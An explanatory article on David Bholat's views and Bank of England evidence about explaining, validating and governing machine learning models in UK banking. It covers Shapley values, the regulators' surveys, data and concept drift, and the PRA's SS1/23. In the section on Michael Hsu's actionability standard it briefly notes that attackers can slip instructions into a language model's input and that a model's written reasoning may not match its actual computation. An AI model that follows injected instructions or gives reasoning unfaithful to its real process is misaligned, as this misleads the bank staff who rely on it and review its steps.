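# David Bholat on explaining, checking and governing machine learning in finance

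## Who is David Bholat, and what evidence did the Bank of England gather on machine learning?

David Bholat is a financial data specialist who has led analytics teams at the Bank of England and Barclays. He has written and spoken about how banks and their supervisors should use machine learning. A machine learning model is a statistical algorithm fitted to data to make predictions or find patterns. Bholat holds that such models often predict better than older methods, but that their complexity makes it hard to tell how any one input affects the result. People still have to choose what a model should predict and how to judge it, and their goals can include fairness as well as accuracy. He also advises caution about forecasts learned from past data, because the economy keeps changing. More recently, he has urged financial firms to accept that they cannot explain AI perfectly and to hold it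 to the standard they already apply to people.

At the Bank, Bholat was a senior manager in Advanced Analytics. At Barclays, Bholat was head of data science for the UK bank, according to American Banker's *David Bholat*, a short author profile. Bholat then joined Faculty, a British company that builds AI systems for other organisations. Faculty's interview *Meet the team* (September 2024) describes Bholat as director of the company's consumer and financial services business units. The University of Essex's *Dr David Bholat* and Central Banking's *David Bholat* give the shorter title of director for financial services, but both profiles are undated, so September 2024 is the latest firm date for the job.

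Four works matter here, and Bholat's role differs in each. The first is a talk, *The impact of machine learning and AI on the UK economy* (Bholat, 2020), which introduced a Bank conference that the pandemic had turned into a set of recorded videos. It opens with a notice that the views are personal and may not be the Bank's. Much of it previews the other speakers' talks, so some of its best-known points are theirs. In December 2020, Bholat and colleagues published an article in the Bank's *Quarterly Bulletin* on how Covid had affected machine learning in UK banks. It used a survey from that August, and further versions of the article appeared in 2021.

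The third is an academic overview, *The assessment* (Bholat and Susskind, 2021), which opened a special issue of the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy* that grew out of the conference. Daniel Susskind, an Oxford economist, had spoken there. The article covers the growing use of AI in finance and its effects on consumers and competition, then discusses central banks and regulators, and ends with a distant future in which AI is far more advanced. Bholat and Susskind conclude that AI will probably transform financial services, in ways that remain complex and uncertain.

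The Faculty interview is the fourth, and the only one from Bholat's time in the private sector. Faculty sells AI to financial firms, so the interview is partly marketing. It is also the fullest statement of Bholat's later views, because the signed journalism is mostly about other subjects. Central Banking lists pieces on data sharing, policy-makers' pay and accounting for banknotes, along with a sponsored panel on big data. The University of Essex mentions commentary in the *Financial Times* and *City A.M.* but names no article.

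### What a machine learning model does in a bank

In credit scoring, for example, a lender has records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and missed payments, and of whether they eventually repaid. An algorithm searches those records for the rule that best separates the people who defaulted from those who did not, and that rule is called the model. The model takes a new applicant's details and returns a probability of default, which the lender can use to refuse the loan or set the interest rate.

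The traditional tool for this is logistic regression, which makes the logarithm of the odds of default a weighted sum of the inputs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here p is the probability of default, each x is an input, and each b is a weight the algorithm has estimated. A person can read such a model directly. If the weight on missed payments is 0.7, each further missed payment roughly doubles the odds of default for any applicant, so a 5% risk rises to a little under 10%.

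Gradient boosting, by contrast, starts by fitting a small decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the applicant that ends in a score. It then fits a second tree to the remaining errors, and may repeat this for hundreds of rounds. The prediction is the sum of all the trees. A missed payment may count heavily for an applicant with a credit card at its limit and hardly at all for one with large savings, so the model has no single weight for missed payments. Gradient boosting models made up 32% of all the AI uses that firms reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), far more than any other type.

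The flexibility of these models makes them useful but also hard to interpret. Bholat said in 2020 that they detect non-linear patterns and handle many inputs but, unlike basic statistical models, make it hard to give particular variables a clear causal meaning. This slightly overstates what the older models can do, because a regression weight shows how an input changes the prediction but doesn't prove that the input causes default. Bholat was discussing central banks' own use of machine learning and their public accountability, not proposing a rule for commercial lenders.

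Still, a bank's supervisor has reason to share the worry. A supervisor who cannot tell why a model rates one loan as safer than another will struggle to judge whether the bank's loss estimates would hold up in a recession, or whether the model is using postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity. Three terms recur in this debate. *Explainability* is the extent to which a person can learn why a model gave a particular output, or how it behaves in general. *Model risk* is the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or misused. *Validation* is testing by people independent of the developers to establish whether a model is sound and fit for its use. Model risk management is the wider set of rules and checks a firm uses to list, build, test, approve and monitor its models.

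In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks and insurers for safety and soundness, which roughly means whether they can absorb losses and stay in business. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. A large lender answers to both. In the credit example, the PRA would care whether the model underestimates defaults, and the FCA would care whether it treats applicants fairly.

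Bholat expected AI to bring those two concerns closer together. Misconduct is often an early sign of trouble with a firm's soundness, and reports of a biased algorithm could lead depositors and investors to lose confidence in a bank. He also said in the talk that better credit models may let some people whom lenders used to shut out get credit at a price that reflects their true risk, while others may do worse than under the old methods. Research by Tarun Ramadorai, a financial economist at Imperial College London, suggested that both effects occur among historically disadvantaged groups.

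Bholat therefore suggested that it "may be wise" to build goals such as fairness into the model's objective function, the quantity that an algorithm minimises or maximises. In its simplest form, that means minimising E + λU, where E is the prediction error, U is some measure of unequal treatment between groups, and λ sets how much accuracy the lender will give up for a fairer result. Choosing U is the hard part because people disagree about what fairness is. Bholat credited the computer scientist Michael Kearns, another speaker, with the point that no algorithm can pick λ, and agreed that people have to decide it.

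Bholat also discussed a risk to the financial system as a whole. If many firms train the best-performing model on similar data, they may all sell at once when a shock comes. He took this concern from Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and contrasted it with a finding by the Bank researcher Joel Suss that machine learning predicts distress at UK banks more accurately than standard models do. He did not settle in the talk whether the benefit outweighs the risk.

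### Four surveys of UK financial firms

Bholat told the conference that most firms in a recent survey already used machine learning. The Bank and the FCA had jointly published that survey five months earlier, and they have since published three more. Bholat is not a named author of any of them, and in 2020 he left the details of the first to Ashley Young, then the Bank's head of fintech.

The series consists of two Bank of England reports titled *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019 and 2022), the 2024 report already mentioned, and the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published on 26 October 2026.

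| Survey | Firms that replied | Share using machine learning or AI | Share of uses that third parties supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 106 of almost 300 | two thirds | a minority |
| 2022 | 71 of 168 | 58%, or 72% with those still developing it | 17% |
| 2024 | 118 | 75% | 33% |
| 2026 | 196, of which 105 answered in full | 86% | 39% |

Neither column of percentages is very safe to read as a trend, though the second is safer than the first. In 2022 the regulators compared their figure of 72% with 67% for 2019, but the 2024 report splits that 72% into 58% of firms using the technology and 14% planning to. On those numbers, the share of firms using it fell after 2019. It is hard to believe that UK finance was giving up machine learning in those years, so it is more likely that a different set of firms answered a somewhat different question.

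None of the samples represents the whole sector. The regulators said in 2019 that the results were not statistically representative. In 2022, 70% of the firms the Bank approached replied, but only 21% of those the FCA approached did. The replies leaned towards larger firms, and no small fintech or start-up took part. Firms that already use machine learning may also be keener to answer. The survey wording then changed from machine learning to the broader term AI. The latest survey was also voluntary, as Whittaker (2026) noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that the regulators again warned against comparing the results directly with earlier years.

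The surveys give a fair picture of what a few dozen to a couple of hundred mostly established firms thought about their own systems. Those firms were uneasy about explainability fairly early. In 2022, when they rated a list of risks to themselves, they put explainability and interpretability at the top, above biased data and model complexity, though they scored every risk as low to medium. The order depends on the question. When the Bank of England and the FCA reported the main risks across firms and consumers together, 52% of respondents named bias, 43% data quality and 36% lack of explainability. Some firms could not say what kind of model they were using because a supplier had built it.

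The 2024 survey included a direct question about understanding. Only 34% of firms using or planning to use AI said they had complete understanding of the technologies they had put in place, and 46% said their understanding was partial. Yet 81% of firms using AI applied some explainability method, and 64% used Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among its inputs by averaging what each input adds over every order in which the inputs can be introduced. The Bank of England and the FCA attributed the lack of complete understanding largely to models bought from outside. Firms were assessing themselves, however, and "complete" understanding of a model with hundreds of decision trees could mean several things.

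Outside suppliers have become more important since. The Bank's 2020 Covid survey had pointed to more outsourcing, and the 2022 survey found no sign of it, but the third-party share then almost doubled in two years. By 2026 suppliers accounted for 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, meaning those with the largest potential impact, up from 35% in 2024. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, also reported that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI they had developed themselves, while 24% claimed it for third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. The 2024 survey asked a different question about understanding, so its figure of 34% can't be compared with the 77% to show progress. The gap between 77% and 24% comes from a single survey, and it matters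 for Bholat's subject because a bank cannot readily test or explain a model whose workings belong to another company. Applying model risk management principles to vendors' models was selected as a governance difficulty by 54% of respondents.

Firms have been less consistent in checking their models than in adopting AI policies. In 2019 most firms using machine learning ran it through their existing model risk management, and many said those frameworks would have to develop. In both early surveys, the most common form of validation was monitoring a model's results against a benchmark. This can show that a model is failing, but not why. In the 2022 case studies, 63% of uses were compared with a conventional model. Four years later, DIGIT reported that 94% of the firms that answered in full had a firm-wide AI policy or set of principles, but only around half monitored their systems on an ongoing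 basis, and about as many reviewed them periodically.

In 2022, 35% of respondents said their governance of machine learning included roles under the Senior Managers regime, the UK rules that make named executives personally accountable. In 2024, 84% of firms using AI said they had an accountable person or persons for their AI framework, the most common of the sixteen governance measures listed. Responsibility for particular uses was more spread out. Firms assigned it to executive leadership in 72% of cases, to developers and data scientists in 64% and to business users in 57%, and most named at least three people or bodies.

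## How far must a bank be able to explain a model?

Bholat's answers to this question in the 2020 talk and the 2024 interview sound quite different. In the talk, he said that central banks value public transparency and accountability, so the opacity of machine learning models is a problem for them. He described new Bank research on making such models explainable as promising. He also expected supervisors to keep making the key decisions themselves, using a model's output alongside information that is hard to quantify.

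In September 2024, discussing what holds private firms back, Bholat told Faculty that boards and executives want some transparency before they trust AI. He said existing techniques provide it only partly, and least of all for generative AI, which produces text or images. He argued that firms therefore "need to accept a little bit of risk" and should hold AI to the same standards as people. "Humans are maybe the ultimate black boxes," he added, because their decisions depend on convention, experience and passing whims, and neurobiologists still aren't sure exactly how the brain works.

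These statements are compatible. In 2020 Bholat was talking about a public authority that must justify itself to citizens, and about models used to advise an official, whereas in 2024 he was talking about private firms and AI that makes decisions itself. His employer's interest in selling AI is a reason to check the later argument carefully, but it doesn't show that he changed his mind.

### The mortgage study that Bholat cited

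Bholat called two papers from 2019 promising, neither of which he wrote. One was by Andreas Joseph, a colleague in the Bank's Advanced Analytics division, who thanked Bholat and others for feedback. The other paper applies more directly to a lender.

Bracke, Datta and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning explainability in finance*, trained a gradient boosting model to predict mortgage defaults. It predicted arrears more accurately than simple decision trees. The team used data on 6 million UK mortgages, according to a post by two of its members, Jung and Bracke (2019), on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground. Jung and Bracke had already previewed the work with Karen Croxson, the FCA's head of research, in the FCA's *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’* (2019).

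The team used a method called Quantitative Input Influence to explain the model, rather than trying to read its hundreds of trees. They changed the inputs, recorded how the predictions moved, and used this to estimate each input's Shapley value. The main drivers included the loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the price of the home) and the current interest rate, which fits earlier economic research. In the blog post, Jung and Bracke ranked the age of the mortgage as the top driver, both in this model and in a simpler one they used for comparison. The two models had very similar drivers overall, but the interest rate was one of the few exceptions.

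Bracke and colleagues found that explanations varied significantly between groups of loans, so they sorted the loans into clusters and explained each cluster separately. The averages that might reassure a bank's managers hide this variation. An applicant wants to know why their own loan was expensive, while a manager is more likely to ask what drives the model in general, or how it differs from the one it replaced.

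It is harder to explain how the prediction changes as a single input rises, and what the model would predict for loans unlike those in its training data. In the simple model, default risk rose in a straight line with the interest rate, but the same plot for the machine learning model was a jumble of dots going up and down. Nobody could tell from it what the model would predict at an interest rate beyond those plotted, such as 10%, without running the model on such cases. The team ran simulations on unfamiliar data and still concluded that "notable model uncertainties" remain. Jung and Bracke went further, writing that any explanation of such a model will always be approximate.

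### How Shapley values divide a prediction

Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, devised these values in 1953 to share out the winnings of a group whose members contribute unequally. In a credit model, the inputs take the place of the members, and the prediction takes the place of the winnings. The Shapley value of input k is

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

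Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out k, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the prediction with only those inputs included. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before k. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when k is added to S. So the formula averages that change over all orderings.

An invented example with two inputs is easier to follow. Suppose a lender's model gives these predictions for a borrower with a high loan-to-value ratio and a high interest rate:

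| Inputs included | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| Neither (the baseline) | 5% |
| High ratio only | 9% |
| High rate only | 7% |
| Both | 15% |

The ratio raises the risk by 4 points if it comes first (from 5% to 9%) and by 8 points if it comes second (from 7% to 15%), an average of 6. The interest rate raises it by 2 points if it comes first and by 6 if it comes second, an average of 4. These averages are the Shapley values, and they always add up to the full change, which here is 10 points.

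On their own, the two inputs would add 4 and 2 points. The other 4 points appear only when both are high, and the method splits them equally. That is a sensible convention, but the data don't show that the ratio caused half of those 4 points.

The number of combinations rises from four with two inputs to more than a quadrillion with 50, so in practice software has to estimate the values. Joseph (2019) names the amount of computation as the main drawback in *Shapley regressions*, the other paper that Bholat cited. Joseph wanted to give machine learning models something like the standard statistical tests that economists run on a regression. His procedure trains a model on one part of the data, calculates Shapley values on another part, and then runs an ordinary regression with those values as its inputs. The regression shows whether an input's contribution is distinguishable from zero.

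In a Bank Underground post about the method, Joseph (2019) applied it to a neural network that predicted changes in UK unemployment a year ahead. Growth in private debt accounted for about 8.4% of the model's output, a statistically significant result. Faster debt growth went with higher predicted unemployment when debt growth was below average, but with lower predicted unemployment when it was above average. An ordinary linear regression would not show this reversal unless the economist already knew to look for it. A central bank could present this kind of explanation to a policy committee, which helps explain why Bholat found the work promising.

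There is a catch, and it affects lenders more than the apple-sharing logic of the method would suggest.

Joseph introduces Shapley values with three siblings who steal apples from a neighbour's tree. Any combination of siblings could plausibly turn up, but some combinations of borrowers' characteristics are rare. If the lender charges more for high-ratio loans, hardly anyone with a low ratio will pay a high rate. The 7% in the table then describes a rare kind of borrower, and the model has had almost no data from which to learn it.

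A second invented model agrees with the first on every loan the lender has made, but gives 13% for that missing combination. The ratio's two steps become 4 points and 2 points, with an average of 3. The rate's become 8 and 6, with an average of 7. The main reason for the borrower's high risk is now the rate instead of the ratio, although both models give the same results for all the lender's real customers. Material from appliedAI, a German AI organisation, shows that changing a 100% accurate classifier only where there are no real data can likewise drastically change the Shapley values.

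Joseph assumes in the paper that inputs are independent of one another. When a reader challenged the blog post, he replied that rough independence was the crucial assumption.

### How well the popular methods work

In *Explainability in machine learning* (June 2026), Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank's Model Review and Development Division tested how much that assumption matters. They generated two artificial data sets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The inputs in one were independent. In the other, most were weakly correlated, with a median correlation of about 0.20 (ignoring the sign), a pattern they consider typical of credit and economic data. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, so they knew the true order of the inputs' importance.

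They fitted four types of model to each data set, from linear regression to a neural network, and applied four explanation methods:

- SHAP, which estimates Shapley values.
- LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction.
- Partial dependence plots, which trace how the average prediction changes as one input varies.
- Permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values and measures how much accuracy the model loses.

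They then compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true one, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, and repeated the exercise 500 times. The scores clustered near 1 when the inputs were independent, but when the inputs were related, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs scored below zero. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while inputs of little importance rose.

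A bank that sees one ranking from one data set should not take it as the truth about its borrowers. The test is weaker evidence of whether the methods describe the *model* correctly, because Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the process that generated the data. When two inputs overlap, a model may rely on the less important one, and an accurate account of that model would then score badly. For a refused applicant, the model's actual reason is the one that matters, even if it is a poor one.

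Studies of credit data are somewhat more favourable to SHAP. García-Céspedes, Alias-Carrascosa and Moreno (2025) found that two versions of it gave very similar results on a real credit database, even with related inputs, although both could be wrong. In *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models*, Alonso-Robisco and Carbó checked explanations against a known truth. They found SHAP better at identifying the relevant inputs, but its explanations could vary significantly with the data and the model.

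García-Céspedes and colleagues also found a problem unrelated to accuracy, which is that a borrower's explanation depends on the lender's other borrowers. In the invented example, if the lender took on riskier customers and the baseline rose from 5% to 8%, the same borrower's 15% would leave only 7 points to explain instead of 10. The stated reasons would change even though the borrower had done nothing.

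As a partial remedy, Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting related inputs as a group. This works in the example, where "loan terms" contribute 10 points in both invented models, however those points are split between the ratio and the rate. But with hundreds of overlapping inputs, choosing the groups is itself a research task. Some versions of SHAP allow for related inputs, but they need either an estimate of how all the inputs vary together or a map of what causes what, and few banks have such a map. Cickovic and Serafino would prefer that banks examine how a model's output changes under structured "what if" variations.

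### What regulators could ask for instead

If explanations are this unreliable, a regulator could ban complex models from important decisions or accept less explanation on certain conditions. In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) lean towards the second option. The paper comes from the Financial Stability Institute, the arm of the Bank for International Settlements that helps financial supervisors, though the views are the writers' own.

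They find it ironic that existing guidance demands the most explanation where a bank is least able to give it. Supervisors expect more frequent and intensive checks on riskier models, and a model that nobody can explain tends to get a high risk rating.

They still start from a fairly strict position. For critical decisions, regulators could require models that people can understand directly, or else informative explanation methods, probably several because one may not be enough. The standard would rise with the risk of the use. Developers would have to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than a simpler one across varied scenarios, because the extra accuracy is not guaranteed, as Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute have argued.

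The more consequential proposal is a waiver that would let a bank use a model somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models. In return, the bank would test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs and strengthen human oversight. It would also install circuit breakers, which automatically stop the model in extreme or unexpected situations. For high-impact uses, the bank would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

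Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that help set how much capital a bank must hold against losses. They suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of exposure, or imposing a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. They also admit that supervisors will need more skilled staff, since even a simple model can be hard to understand. Requiring banks to produce SHAP charts is of very little use if the regulator cannot judge whether the charts are good.

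All this is compatible with Bholat's advice to accept a little risk, though the waiver requires evidence of better outcomes. Faculty quotes Bholat as saying that people should feel comfortable with AI decisions "especially if" there is such evidence, so it strengthens his case but isn't strictly a condition of it.

### Should AI meet the same standard as people?

Bholat did not set out the comparison with people as a formal argument, but it runs roughly like this:

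1. Nobody can fully explain how a person reaches a decision.
2. Banks nevertheless trust people to make decisions.
3. Banks should hold AI to the same standard as people.
4. So banks should be comfortable letting AI make decisions that they cannot fully explain, especially if it produces better outcomes.

Croxson, Bracke and Jung, all staff at the regulators, had made a similar comparison in the FCA article five years earlier. They noted that people cannot explain their decisions perfectly either, and that patients take some highly successful drugs although nobody knows exactly how the drugs work. They argued for "sufficient interpretability", a level of explanation that depends on the decision and on who is asking.

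The first premise is true, but a bank doesn't need its staff to explain their decisions in terms of neurobiology. A manager who doubts a loan can ask the underwriter why the file contains no proof of income, check the answer, and retrain or discipline the underwriter if the answer is bad. Bholat has a point that the underwriter may be rationalising after the fact, but the manager can still check what they say, and expecting to have to explain a decision probably makes people more careful. The threat of losing a job can't influence a model, although it can influence the people who approve it.

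The second premise leaves out that banks trust people because of controls such as lending limits, second signatures and reviews of sampled files. Holding AI to the same standard would mean subjecting it to comparably strong controls, not just feeling comfortable with it.

Scale is the more serious objection. Suppose 100 underwriters each decide 1,000 applications a year, and one of them habitually misreads the accounts of self-employed people. That mistake can affect at most 1,000 applications, but if a single model with the same flaw decides all 100,000, every application is exposed to it. Different people's errors also tend to partly offset one another, whereas a model repeats its error every time.

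The best reply is that this consistency also makes a model easier to examine. A bank can submit the same application thousands of times and change only the applicant's employment status. It couldn't do this with an underwriter, who would remember the previous application. Underwriters trained in the same office may also share a prejudice. So the third premise can hold if "the same standard" means the same tolerance for harm. But a flaw in a model affects more applicants than a flaw in one employee's judgment, so a bank would need stronger evidence about the model than about any one employee.

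Evidence of better outcomes is hard to get in lending, because mortgage defaults can take years to appear and a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. This weakens the comparison with drugs, which people trust because they have been rigorously tested.

In *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*, Michael Hsu, who led the US regulator of national banks until February 2025, suggests a way to avoid some of this difficulty. He argues that explanation was always a means to an end. When a conventional risk model fails, understanding it shows the bank which part to repair. Nobody can yet do this with the billions of parameters in a large language model. Hsu therefore argues that regulators should ask about "actionability", meaning whether the bank can see enough of the whole system to diagnose a failure and fix it.

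Hsu's main example is an investigation into possible money laundering. The bank's compliance team writes a chain of ten prompts for a language model, rather than asking it directly whether a transaction is suspicious. The model summarises the transaction, marks each warning sign true or false, lists possible innocent and criminal explanations, identifies missing customer information, and eventually recommends whether to file a report. A reviewer can check each step, find the one that went wrong and rewrite its prompt.

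This argument is stronger than the comparison with brains, because it offers something a supervisor can test instead of a feeling of comfort. It has limits, several of which Hsu concedes. Long chains of prompts can become brittle, and an attacker can slip instructions into the model's input. A model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer. The model therefore remains opaque within each step, and the bank can fix only the failures that someone notices.

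Actionability is a better standard for a bank's internal investigation than for explaining a refused mortgage. Hsu's test is whether the bank can fix its system, but the applicant needs to know what to correct or contest now. US law already requires lenders to give borrowers specific reasons for an adverse credit decision, as Croxson, Bracke and Jung noted in the FCA article, but a reason helps only if the applicant can use it. In the experiment behind the FCA's *Credit where credit is due*, participants tried to spot credit decisions based on incorrect data or on flawed logic in the algorithm. The style of explanation significantly affected how well they judged the decisions, but the effect depended on the type of error.

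## How should a bank check a model when conditions change?

A model can work as its developers intended and still be wrong if borrowers no longer behave as they did in the training data. Explaining how the model works won't reveal this. The pandemic made this a practical problem for UK banks, and in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) reported how the banks thought their models had performed.

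### The August 2020 survey

PRA supervisors sent out the questions in August 2020, and 32 firms chose to reply: 17 UK banks, nine foreign banks with operations in the UK, and six insurers. Bholat and colleagues left the insurers out of the results because six were too few to represent the sector. The 26 banks held about 88% of UK bank assets and included every bank in the PRA's top category, which is for banks whose failure could do the most damage to the financial system.

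| Effect of Covid on | Higher or better | Lower or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of machine learning and data science | 50% (13 banks) | none |
| Funding or staffing of existing projects | 16% (4 banks) | a similar number |
| Funding or staffing of planned projects | 23% (6 banks) | 11.5% (3 banks) |
| Model performance | 8% (2 banks) | about 35% (9 banks) |

The numbers of banks are approximate and assume that all 26 answered each question. The 8% comes from a later journal version, *How Has the Covid-19 Crisis Impacted the Use of Machine Learning* (Bholat, Thew and Gharbawi, 2021). The Bank published a short summary in February 2021, and Bholat co-wrote a related blog post that April for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, which lists it on its *External authors* page. These publications repeat the same results, so they don't strengthen the evidence.

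The top row surprised Bholat and colleagues, who had expected banks to cut back on machine learning because businesses usually cut investment in a downturn. About a third of banks had more applications running than before the pandemic, and about 35% had more planned, but fewer had raised the funding for either. Some also reported trouble hiring and keeping skilled staff. These banks were probably adding models faster than they were adding the capacity to look after them.

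Only the finding on performance matters for validation, and it is fairly rough. Banks could describe an effect only as small or large, so a bank with a slightly worse chatbot and a bank with useless loss estimates could both count towards the 35%. Bholat and colleagues acknowledge this and call for more research on how much the affected models matter to banks' finances. Each bank also counts equally, whatever its size, so the figure does not mean that 35% of lending relied on models that had got worse.

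The survey also cannot show that machine learning coped worse than older methods, because its question covered machine learning together with other data science and left out conventional models. Bholat and colleagues attribute the damage to rising unemployment and to mortgage forbearance, where lenders let borrowers pause or reduce their payments. They add that banks had to recalibrate their traditional models too.

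### Data drift and concept drift

Bholat and colleagues define data drift as a change in the underlying data, and concept drift as a change in the data's statistical properties. These definitions are loose, because a change in the data normally changes its statistical properties as well. The usual distinction is easier to see in symbols. If x stands for a borrower's details and y for whether the borrower defaults, then

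P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Data drift is a change in P(x), how common each kind of borrower is. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the chance that a given kind of borrower will default. A credit model estimates only P(y | x), so data drift alone doesn't necessarily make it wrong, although it may bring in kinds of borrowers that were rare in its training data.

A hypothetical lender has 10,000 borrowers. In a normal year, 200 of them see their income fall, and the model gives each of those 200 a 20% risk of default. Then a pandemic raises the number whose income falls to 1,000.

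| Situation | Borrowers whose income fell | Defaults predicted | Defaults recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Pandemic without payment holidays | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Pandemic with payment holidays | 1,000 | 200 | 50 |

Without payment holidays, the lender faces only data drift. It has five times as many struggling borrowers, but each still has a 20% risk of default, so the model predicts the losses correctly. A payment holiday lets people stop paying for a while without the lender recording a default. This adds concept drift, because the same fall in income now leads to a recorded default only 5% of the time.

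The model's explanation of each score is the same in every row of the table. If the baseline risk is 5% and the fall in income is the only unusual thing about a borrower, the Shapley value for that fall is always 15 percentage points. This accurately describes the model, which has not changed. Checking the inputs doesn't help much either, because the check would raise the same alarm with or without payment holidays.

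Comparing predictions with outcomes exposes the fault. If 1,000 borrowers each had an independent 20% risk of default, the number of defaults would usually be within about 25 of 200. Borrowers' fortunes tend to move together in a recession, so the real range is wider, but the lender should still look for a cause if only 50 default.

But payment holidays also delay the outcomes. If 90 of the other 150 borrowers default once their holidays end, the total rises to 140. A lender that had hurriedly retrained its model on the first 50 would then predict little more than a third of the defaults. An outcome check shows that something has changed, but someone who knows about the payment holidays still has to work out what changed.

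The government's Bounce Back Loans caused a different problem. The state guaranteed these loans in full, and lenders approved them without assessing whether borrowers were creditworthy. Businesses made more than 1.6 million applications between March and October 2020. Bholat and colleagues report, from the Bank's market contacts, that banks were using machine learning to find the riskier loans in such portfolios. They present this as a benefit, and it may well have been one. But if a model had been trained on borrowers who had passed a credit check, its training data would have included few borrowers like these, so banks would have needed to compare its early scores carefully with whether the borrowers repaid.

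### More continuous validation

The clearest conclusion about validation is in the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*, the short summary published in February 2021. The Bank wrote that banks needed "more continuous monitoring and validation" than static methods provide, because performance had changed. This is the Bank's conclusion, though a closing note thanks Thew, Gharbawi and Bholat for helping to prepare the post. In the articles Bholat signed, the closest statement is that monitoring for both kinds of drift is one of the key challenges for firms.

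In static validation, developers typically fit the model to part of their data and test it on the rest. An independent team reviews the results, approves the model and reviews it again on a fixed date. Both parts of the data usually come from the same period, so a model can pass the test easily and then fail when conditions change. Under a more continuous approach, the bank would compare new borrowers with the training data every week or month, compare predictions with outcomes as they arrive, and start a full review if either difference exceeded a set limit.

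The survey doesn't directly support this advice, because nobody asked the banks how often they validated their models or checked whether those that validated more often fared better. The advice rests on reasoning, which is good but leaves out some drawbacks. A bank that tests 50 inputs every week, with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, will get about 26 false alarms a year, and staff may start to ignore them. Also, automated checks run by a model's own developers are monitoring rather than validation, because nobody independent is judging the model.

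In the March 2020 talk, Bholat had already given a reason to keep checking models outside a crisis. AI had done best at tasks such as recognising faces and playing the board game Go, where the target stays still or the rules are fixed, whereas financial markets keep changing, partly because people act on models' predictions. This is a version of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that patterns in past data may break down once a policy relies on them. Bholat drew this lesson from two other speakers, the Essex economist Sheri Markose and Andy Haldane, then the Bank's chief economist.

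This can happen without a pandemic. Suppose a lender's model associates applying for a loan after midnight with a higher risk of default, and the lender starts charging those applicants more. Some applicants learn to apply at lunchtime, which weakens the signal. Others pay the higher rate and default because of it, which makes the signal look stronger than it was. The lender's own decisions have changed P(y | x), and it cannot fix this permanently because the next version of the model will change behaviour again.

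### Models that banks buy in

The survey also asked how Covid had affected banks' use of outside suppliers. Smaller banks reported a positive effect at every stage of the work, most of all in data collection and in model testing and validation. Large banks reported a positive effect for outsourced platforms and infrastructure. Bholat and colleagues use "positive" vaguely, to cover performance, impact and use. If it mostly meant more use, some smaller banks were handing part of the checking to suppliers in a year when checking was unusually hard.

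Bholat and colleagues warn that models bought from suppliers may be harder to interpret and monitor. A bank can see that it recorded 50 defaults when a supplier's model predicted 200, but it may not know whether the supplier trained the model on data from a period with payment holidays.

They also warn that if several banks use the same model from the same supplier, the banks may start to behave alike, which could put the whole financial system at risk. Bholat reported a similar worry in the talk but attributed it to Danielsson. In this article, he and his co-authors give the warning themselves and identify a more specific cause.

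Better validation at each bank would not remove this danger. Five banks could each test the same credit model on their own customers and find it accurate. If the model then began rating restaurant workers as riskier, all five would refuse them loans in the same month, and each would see only its own refusals. Continuous validation might even make the banks react more alike, if all five had set similar limits and reached them together. Only a regulator, or perhaps the model's supplier, could see the effect across all five banks.

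### What the PRA expects under SS1/23

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published its general expectations in *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) on 17 May 2023, and they took effect a year later. They came after Bholat's work at the Bank, and there is no evidence that Bholat or the survey influenced them. Regulators had already set out similar ideas. The PRA had model risk principles for stress tests in force by January 2019, and American regulators had asked banks to monitor their models continually as early as 2011.

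SS1/23 has five principles. The PRA expects a bank to:

1. Identify its models and rank them by risk.
2. Govern them from the board down, with a named executive responsible.
3. Develop, implement and use them soundly.
4. Validate them independently.
5. Have remedies ready for models that underperform.

The principles apply only to banks, building societies and the largest investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. They don't cover insurers, credit unions or branches of foreign banks, though other firms may follow them voluntarily. The Prudential Regulation Authority first proposed the principles for all UK banks and then narrowed the scope, as its *PS6/23* (2023) shows. The narrower scope leaves a gap, because many smaller banks have no such permission, and in 2020 it was the smaller banks that reported benefiting from outside suppliers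 at every stage.

SS1/23's approach to validation is close to what the Bank had called for in 2021. The PRA counts ongoing performance monitoring as part of validation, along with an independent review of the model and a check that the bank has implemented it correctly. A bank should monitor each model against limits it set during development, and decide whether changes in its customers or the market call for an adjustment, a recalibration or a new model. It should also revalidate the model from time to time, usually in less detail than in the first validation. The PRA sets no intervals for these checks, and their frequency depends on the risk tier the bank has assigned to the model.

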